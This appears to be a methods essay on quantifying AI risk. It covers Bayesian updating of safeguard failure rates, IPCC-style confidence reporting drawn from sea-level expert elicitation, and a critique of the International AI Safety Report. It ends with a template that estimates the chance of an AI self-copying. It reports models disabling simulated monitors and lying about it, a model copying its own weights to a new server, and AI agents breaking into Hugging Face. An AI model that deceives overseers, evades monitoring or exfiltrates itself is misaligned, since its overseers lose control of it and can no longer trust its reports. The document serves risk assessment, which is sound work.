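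Suppose interviews persuade a reviewer that fear of side effects has a 60% chance of lowering uptake. A survey then produces a result that is three times as likely if this is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 1.5 to 4.5, a probability of 82%. The same result would move a more sceptical reviewer from 20% to 43%. No standard rule exists for turning an interview into a probability, so reviewers can publish the results for both sceptical and enthusiastic priors and let readers choose. The choice of prior hardly matters when there is plenty of quantitative data.

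AI risk assessments often have little data, so the prior matters a lot. Suppose experts put the chance that a safeguard fails in a given year at 10%. Twenty companies have each used it for three years, making 60 deployment-years, without a failure. The analyst treats the experts' opinion as if it came from a number of earlier observations, called its weight:

updated rate = (experts' rate × weight + observed failures) ÷ (weight + observed years)

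If the opinion is worth 20 observations, the updated rate is (2 + 0) ÷ (20 + 60), or 2.5%. If it is worth 100, the rate is (10 + 0) ÷ (100 + 60), or 6.25%.

The experts' uncertainty can help the analyst choose a weight. In a beta distribution, which analysts normally use for such rates, a weight of 20 corresponds to a 90% range of about 2% to 23%, and a weight of 100 to about 6% to 15%. Experts' ranges are usually too narrow, so it makes sense to use a lower weight than their range implies.

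The analyst may also want to give the data less weight. If the safeguard was used on weaker AI systems than today's during those 60 years, the analyst might count each year as half an observation. With an expert weight of 20, the updated rate is then 2 ÷ (20 + 30), or 4%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The update is valid only if the experts didn't use the 60 deployment-years of data to reach their estimate. If they did, their 10% already reflects the data. Suppose their opinion is worth 100 observations, and 60 of those are the deployment-years. The correct rate is then 10%, and updating it to 6.25% counts the data twice, which makes the safeguard seem more reliable than it is. An opinion worth 20 observations can't fully reflect 60 deployment-years, so if the experts say they used the record, the analyst should ask how much they relied on it.

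It is easy to count evidence twice because a good elicitation gives all the experts the same evidence file. If the file includes the safeguard's record, the analyst can't add that record again afterwards. The analyst can leave the record out of the file and ask the experts whether they know it from elsewhere, or update only with data from after the elicitation. Asking experts to ignore what they already know is less reliable. A table listing the evidence behind each number in the model makes duplicates easier to find.

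Experts who rely on the same sources cause a similar problem. Suppose five experts all say 10%, and each opinion is worth 20 observations. If they learned from entirely separate experience, their combined opinion is worth 100 observations, and the updated rate is 6.25%. If all five got their view from one report, they are worth 20 observations together, and the rate is 2.5%. For cases in between, a rough formula is

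effective number of experts = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of experts and r is the correlation between their errors. With five experts and a correlation of 0.5, the panel counts as 1.7 experts, or 33 observations, and the updated rate is 3.6%. Questions with known answers give some idea of the correlation. Without them, the analyst can try several values.

### Missing scenarios and false precision

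A model with nine scenarios leaves out many attacks, including some that nobody has thought of. Jackson and colleagues report that discussions at a workshop of 22 experts suggested many current models may give only a lower bound on the total risk. Treating a model's result as a lower bound assumes that the estimates for the included scenarios aren't too high.

A lower bound can show that a risk is above a limit, but not that it is below one. If a company's limit is $500 million of expected damage a year and its model gives a lower bound of $400 million, the company hasn't shown that it meets the limit. It could add an allowance for attacks outside the model. SaferAI set this allowance to zero for simplicity. The company could also ask experts to estimate the total directly. If they estimate $1 billion, someone needs to explain why that is $600 million more than the model's figure.

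SaferAI's scenarios lean towards attacks that were common in the past. Murray and colleagues mention AI agents acting as attackers, but argue that such new scenarios are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. Seven months after they published the method, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. New scenarios may still account for little of the total damage, so this doesn't refute their argument, but a model of human criminals would have missed the attack.

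Extra detail can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Workshop participants warned that small changes in poorly supported assumptions may greatly change a detailed model's results. The analyst can vary each input across its plausible range to see which inputs affect the total most, then simplify the steps that barely affect it. The analyst should also round the published result to match its uncertainty, for example by giving the ransomware estimate as "tens or hundreds of millions of dollars" instead of "$60.3 million".

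Even a correct average can be misleading. Major data-damaging worms cost an average of about $0.65 billion a year from 2009 to 2025, but the entire $11 billion loss came in a single year. SaferAI's ranges describe uncertainty about the average, not how bad a single year could be, so Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

### What the workshop left unresolved

Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on which type of model suits which AI risk, but workshop participants increasingly agreed that the field should use several models. Two models might give different estimates of the total damage and still rank three safeguards in the same order, which may be all a decision-maker needs. But similar results mean little if the models rely on the same experts or data, and it isn't clear how best to combine models whose results differ.

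Validating these models is harder still, because the catastrophes they describe haven't happened. Researchers can test some parts of a model. If it assumes that AI doubles a beginner's chance of completing one step, they can give randomly chosen beginners access to AI and compare their success rate with that of beginners without it. They can also compare a model's forecasts with later losses. If it predicts a tenfold increase in damage and losses stay flat, something in it is probably wrong. Neither test would show that the model's estimate for a catastrophe is right.

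Baselines will get harder to measure as more attackers use AI without anyone knowing. Eventually researchers may have to recruit people to attempt the same tasks without AI. Participants disagreed about how often to update a model, though most thought that important new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, should prompt an update even if none is scheduled.

Some participants wanted AI developers to build at least the baseline models and outside evaluators to challenge those models. They cautioned against letting an organisation audit a developer that also pays it for other services. It is unclear who would pay for this work and how much confidential information the evaluators would see.

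### When not to give a single number

A simulation will always produce a total, even from bad inputs. Analysts should not reduce the result to one number in these cases:

- One poorly known input changes the total by a factor of ten or more. Publish the total for several values of that input.
- Two reasonable models give answers on opposite sides of the limit that matters for the decision. With a limit of 10%, the five-step attack passes if the steps are independent (3%) and fails if they share a cause (16%). Publish both answers and the assumption that separates them.
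- The question is whether a system is safe enough, and the model leaves out important scenarios. Publish the total as a lower bound.
- Most of the steps have no data and no close precedent, as with permanent loss of human control over AI. Publish the chain of steps with the arguments for each, and give numbers only for the steps that people have tested.

A company can sometimes choose between safeguards without knowing the total expected damage. In the ransomware example, a safeguard that halves the chance of success and changes nothing else halves the expected damage, whether that damage is $7 million or $540 million. If another safeguard costs the same and only reduces the number of attempts by a tenth, the first is better at either figure. The company needs the total only to decide whether the better safeguard is worth its price.

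## Reporting confidence and disagreement

The people who decide whether a safeguard is worthwhile usually read only a summary of the risk model behind it. That summary has to explain in a few lines how likely the harm is, how good the evidence is and where experts disagree. Climate scientists have written such summaries since 1990. Their hardest case, the melting of the polar ice sheets, resembles AI risk because the worst outcomes depend on processes that nobody has observed from start to finish.

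### Likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses two scales to report its findings. The likelihood scale assigns words to probability ranges, so "likely" means 66% to 100% and "very likely" means 90% to 100%. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and describes how well supported a finding is. IPCC authors judge confidence from the type, amount and consistency of the evidence and from how far that evidence and the experts agree.

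The two can come apart, since a 50% chance can rest on a great deal of evidence or on almost none.

The IPCC has formally separated the two scales since its 2013 report. Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023) describe its earlier practice in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*. The IPCC's first three reports, from 1990 to 2001, treated a gap in knowledge as a low probability when they called a rapid loss of ice from West Antarctica this century "unlikely", of "low" likelihood or "very unlikely". Researchers then made a series of observations that the ice-sheet models could not explain, and the IPCC wrote in its 2007 report that it could not assess the likelihood at all.

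Readers can misunderstand even a carefully defined word. The 2013 IPCC report gave "likely" ranges for sea-level rise, meaning ranges with about a 66% chance of containing the true figure. Kopp and colleagues looked at five regional assessments that used these ranges without an IPCC author on the team. Four treated the range as having a 90% probability and one as having 66% to 100%, so none used the intended meaning. A planner who assumes 90% will think that a rise above the range has a 5% chance when it has about 17%. It is safer to print the number next to the word.

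### Asking 22 experts about the ice sheets

Ice-sheet models still leave out some of the processes that could raise sea level fastest. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) therefore used the judgments of 22 experts, collected at two-day workshops near London and in Washington. The team invited nine others, but four could not come and five did not want to. The team included Cooke and used his method, weighting the experts by their answers to 16 seed questions.

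The experts gave their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for snow accumulation, meltwater run-off and the discharge of ice into the sea. They did this for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, for four dates up to 2300, and for warming of 2°C or 5°C by 2100. They also judged how likely extremes are to occur together, for example how likely run-off from Greenland is to exceed its 95% quantile if discharge does. With 5°C of warming, including the links between ice sheets raised the 95% quantile for their total contribution to sea level by 2300 from 8.2 to 9.7 metres.

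Eight experts, six from the American workshop and two from the European one, passed the cut-off for statistical accuracy and received all the weight. The cut-off that gave the best combined score would have left only two experts, so Bamber and colleagues chose a looser one to keep both workshops represented, which made the ranges somewhat wider. They also had to drop answers from one expert who had used different definitions and another who had misread the baseline.

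The pooled median estimate was that ice sheets would add 26 centimetres to sea level by 2100 at 2°C of warming and 51 centimetres at 5°C, with a 5% chance of exceeding 81 and 178 centimetres respectively. Including the expansion of warming seawater and other sources brought the total at 5°C to 1.11 metres, with a 90% range of 0.62 to 2.38. Expert uncertainty had grown since a similar study in 2012, despite six years of research. Bamber and colleagues note that this is not unusual, because people who understand a problem better may also see more ways things could go wrong.

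### Why the IPCC kept the elicitation separate

*AR6 WGI Chapter 09* (2021), the sea-level chapter of the IPCC's sixth assessment, combines the experts' ice-sheet figures with its own estimates for the other sources. These are its projections for 2100, in metres above the 1995–2014 average, with the middle 66% of each distribution in brackets.

| Basis for the ice-sheet figures | Low emissions | High emissions |
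|---|---|---|
| Processes with at least medium confidence | 0.44 (0.32–0.62) | 0.77 (0.63–1.01) |
| A model in which tall ice cliffs collapse | 0.41 (0.35–0.48) | 0.99 (0.82–1.19) |
| The expert elicitation | 0.53 (0.38–0.80) | 1.01 (0.70–1.61) |

Only the ranges in the top row are labeled "likely". Kopp and colleagues, several of whom worked on the chapter, explain that there was limited evidence and low agreement about collapsing ice cliffs, and possibly about other processes the experts had in mind. The chapter assigns low confidence to any projection that includes these processes. Averaging the rows would have required weighting each one, and nobody had a good basis for choosing the weights.

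Instead, the authors used a probability box, or p-box, which contains all the distributions without weighting them. Its middle range runs from the lowest of the 17% quantiles to the highest of the 83% quantiles. For high emissions, the three rows give a range of 0.63 to 1.61 metres, and under every row there is at least a 66% chance that the true value lies in it. The range is 0.98 metres wide, compared with 0.38 metres for the top row alone, which shows how much the result depends on the disputed processes.

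Critics have attacked this use of experts from both sides. Some think the IPCC gives the worst cases too little prominence. Willy Aspinall, one of Bamber's co-authors, said in a University of Bristol press release that looking only at the "likely" range, as the 2013 report did, will probably lead people to misjudge the risks. The elicitation results support his view, since the 83% quantile for 2200 in the 5°C world is 2.5 metres and the 95% quantile is 7.5 metres. The 2021 report partly addresses this criticism. A co-author of another expert survey welcomed the change on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2021), noting that the extra uncertainty is all on the high side.

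Others doubt that the pooled figures deserve much weight. Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal criticised the 2012 elicitation and proposed another way of combining the experts' answers. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke defended their work and analysed the alternative in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”* (2016). The sceptics have a point about the later study too, because its results depend partly on a cut-off that the analysts chose, and most of the participating experts had no influence on the final numbers.

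Given both criticisms, keeping the rows separate but in one table was a good decision. A planner can see the higher figures and know that they rest on weaker evidence. An IPCC special report in 2019 had already suggested that people planning something they can easily change later may prefer the likely range, while those building critical infrastructure should also consider higher figures from methods such as elicitation.

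The 2021 chapter still has two weaknesses. It gives low-confidence projections only for very high and low emissions, although current policies would put the world between them. It also calls an extra metre of rise by 2100 a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline", even though the authors had found the likelihood of the processes involved too uncertain to state.

Researchers have since merged the models and the expert elicitation into one probability distribution. Horton and Grandey put its 95th percentile for high emissions at 1.9 metres of sea-level rise by 2100. Engineers who need one design figure will find the merged distribution easier to use, but they can no longer tell how much of the figure comes from expert opinion.

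### How the International AI Safety Report handles mixed evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. Its second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February. Over 100 experts contributed, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report makes no policy recommendations. It describes the evidence as uneven, with robust data on some risks but a reliance on modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis for others, particularly those from future capabilities.

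One question in forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute was whether AI progress could speed up so much that two years would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Reporting both figures shows readers which groups disagree and by how much, and a policymaker can test a plan against each.

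Bengio and colleagues then write that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%" for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, without saying which forecasters. They presumably mean the superforecasters, since the experts had started at 20%. If so, the superforecasters' overall figure already includes a sizeable chance of those scenarios. A forecaster who gives the scenarios a 30% chance, and puts the chance of a sharp acceleration at 18% if they happen and 8% overall, must put it at about 3.7% if they don't.

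The report also includes four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body:

- progress stalls, and AI still needs a lot of human help with longer tasks
- progress slows, and AI becomes a useful assistant
- progress continues, and AI can do many professional tasks that take people a month
- progress accelerates, and AI matches or surpasses people at mental work

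Each of the OECD's four scenarios comes with a historical parallel, such as the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off. The OECD calls all four plausible and gives no probabilities. This is reasonable if the scenarios are only for testing plans. Kopp and colleagues make a similar distinction in climate work between projections, which describe how likely different futures are, and scenarios, which help people make decisions. But many readers will assume that the four scenarios are about equally likely. One person could also put the chance of a stall in progress at 5% and another at 40%, and both could cite the report in support.

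Elsewhere the authors write that "experts disagree", which is more useful when they explain why. For example, they say that economists' forecasts for jobs differ partly because economists make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, so a reader can look for evidence on that assumption. When the authors give no groups, numbers or reasons, the reader learns only that the question is open.

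### Loss of control without a probability

In the chapter on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues break the claim into three conditions. AI systems would need capabilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. Like a list of premises, this breakdown lets readers see which evidence belongs to which condition.

The capability evidence comes mostly from laboratories. Models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" have switched off simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model given the opportunity copied what it was told were its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. But models could not reliably complete other steps needed to copy themselves, such as passing cloud-computing companies' identity checks.

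For the second condition, the authors describe how training can give an AI system the wrong goal. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This shows that the mechanism is real, but a result from a simple game is weak evidence of how often it will affect much more capable systems. For the third condition, the authors mainly reason from incentives, since companies may cut back on safeguards that are costly or slow.

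They write that some experts consider even human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They attribute the disagreement to different views about future capabilities, tendencies and deployment. This describes the dispute fairly, but readers can't tell from it how many experts hold each view, how strong either side's arguments are or what evidence would change anyone's mind. The citation counts, six for the first position and four for the second, don't help because they reflect what the report's writers chose to cite.

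The chapter's reassuring conclusion needed more explanation. Bengio and colleagues state without qualification that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control. But they also report that models increasingly recognise tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. They therefore can't be fully confident that the capabilities are absent. A confidence rating would have required them to say how much this problem with testing weakens their conclusion.

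### What events have overtaken

The report covers evidence published before December 2025, so by December 2026 all of it was at least a year old. Several of its statements about the future now look inaccurate.

FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult maths problems. The experts gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of its undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. The Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped to prove in November 2026, is far harder than any undergraduate problem, so both forecasts look almost certainly too slow. But only a score on the same set of problems can formally resolve the forecasts, because a system that finds one great proof might still make mistakes on a timed test. A reviewer should mark them "probably overtaken" and enter the benchmark score beside them.

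Bengio and colleagues also extrapolate a trend in software work. AI agents could succeed about 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 30 minutes, and the length of these tasks had been doubling every seven months. If that continued, agents would reach eight-hour tasks after four doublings, or 28 months, around spring 2028. By December 2026, the best models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" may mean less than 80% of the time, so the comparison isn't exact, but progress seems to have been faster than the trend. The statement that agents reliably fail on longer tasks is also out of date.

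The OECD's first scenario assumed that progress would stall after 2025. Progress has continued, although it could still stall later. Because the OECD gave the scenario no probability, nobody can score it or work out how much more likely the other three have become.

The 20% and 8% figures for a sharp acceleration remain unsettled, but they predate the events of 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face also weakens the report's general finding that worrying behaviour appears in basic forms in laboratories and usually fails or gets caught, though it doesn't show that an AI system can stay out of human control for long.

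### What a common confidence scale would add or hide

The AI report has no confidence scale like the IPCC's. Adding one would help readers distinguish stronger from weaker findings, which now appear in similar prose. The finding that models can switch off a simulated monitor when told to pursue a goal at all costs could receive high confidence, because researchers have observed it. The claim that current systems can't cause a lasting loss of control might receive medium confidence at best. Readers could also track changes in the ratings between editions, as Kopp and colleagues did with the IPCC's wording on ice.

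However, a rating can hide why confidence is low. Nobody may have studied the question, in which case it needs research, or many people may have studied it and reached opposite conclusions, in which case the report needs to explain the dispute. Agreement is also weak evidence in a field where many experts rely on the same few papers. And some readers will take "low confidence" to mean "low risk", just as they might with GRADE's "very low" certainty.

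Where authors put a rating matters too. A sea-level assessment for Maryland kept less certain projections out of the main table and described them in the text below, to avoid making both sets look equally solid. But people copy tables and skip text, so they may miss the less certain projections. The IPCC's approach of putting both sets in the table, clearly labelled, is better.

AI risk assessors should rate their confidence in individual findings rather than in a whole risk, briefly explain each rating, and give a likelihood only when they can also give a number. If they can't, "we cannot assess the likelihood" is more accurate than "unlikely".

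### A reporting template, filled in

A good report of mixed evidence needs a precise claim, a table with one row for each strand of evidence, the estimate with each strand left out in turn, the main disagreements, and a list of events that would change the estimate. An example of a precise claim is that by 31 December 2028, at least one AI model will copy itself to a server outside its developer's control, without anyone telling it to, and run there for at least a day.

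Suppose a review team gives an 80% chance that some model will be able to do this by then, a 40% chance that one will try if it is able, and a 50% chance that the attempt will get past the safeguards. The product is 16%. The safeguard tests, the expert panel and all the estimates in the table are invented, but the other findings are real.

| Strand | Finding | Appraisal | Direction | Estimate without it |
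|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Models could obtain computing power but struggled with other steps | Early 2025 models; later ones are much stronger | Lowers | 18% |
| Capability trend | Length of software tasks doubled every seven months | Good record, but recent progress was faster | Raises | 12% |
| Behaviour experiments | A model copied what it was told were its weights | Shows that it can happen, not how often | Raises | 14% |
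| Incidents | AI agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face | Real systems, but unauthorised access is not self-copying | Raises | 12% |
| Theoretical argument | A copy lets an agent pursue its goal after a shutdown | Assumes that copying helps overall and that the goal gives no weight to human control | Raises | 10% |
| Safeguard tests | Monitors stopped 70% of attempts | No test included staff who had to respond to alarms | Lowers | 22% |
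| Expert panel | Median of 30% for the whole claim | Panel had read the evidence above | Used only as a check | 16% |

To fill in the last column, the team asks what it would have estimated without that strand. Without the theoretical argument, it would have put the chance that a model tries at 25%, making the overall estimate 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 10%. Writing down an estimate each time a new strand comes in, or asking a colleague who hasn't seen the strand, is more reliable than working out the estimate afterwards.

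The results run from 10% to 22%, and comparing them shows what the conclusion depends on. Someone who rejects theoretical arguments altogether would still estimate 10%, while someone who distrusts the safeguard tests should be noticeably more worried than the team. The spread should not be read as a 90% range, because all the estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

The team then describes each important disagreement, with the positions, the reasons and what could settle it:

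- Panel members who answered below 10% think developers will train models not to copy themselves. Those above 50% think some developer will fail to. Tests of many developers' models, with no instruction to copy, would help to settle this.
- The panel's median is almost twice the team's estimate. The panel may have counted routes that the three steps leave out, or copies that run for less than a day. The team should ask its members before publishing.

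Finally, the team writes down what would change the estimate, and by how much, before any of it happens:

- If a model completes every step of self-copying in a realistic test, the first probability rises to 100% and the estimate to 20%.
- If models that are able to copy themselves never try in 1,000 realistic runs, the second probability falls to 20% and the estimate to 8%.
- If a developer confirms a copy that meets the definition, the claim is true and the estimate is no longer needed.
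- If none of this happens within six months, the team reviews every row anyway.

Setting the numbers in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. The team can still depart from them, but it has to say why.

The summary for decision-makers can then be short: "We estimate a 16% chance that an AI model will copy itself to an outside server by the end of 2028 and run there for at least a day. Our estimate ranges from 10% to 22% when we leave out any one kind of evidence, and a separate expert panel estimated 30%. Our confidence is low, mainly because we don't know whether a model that could do this would try."
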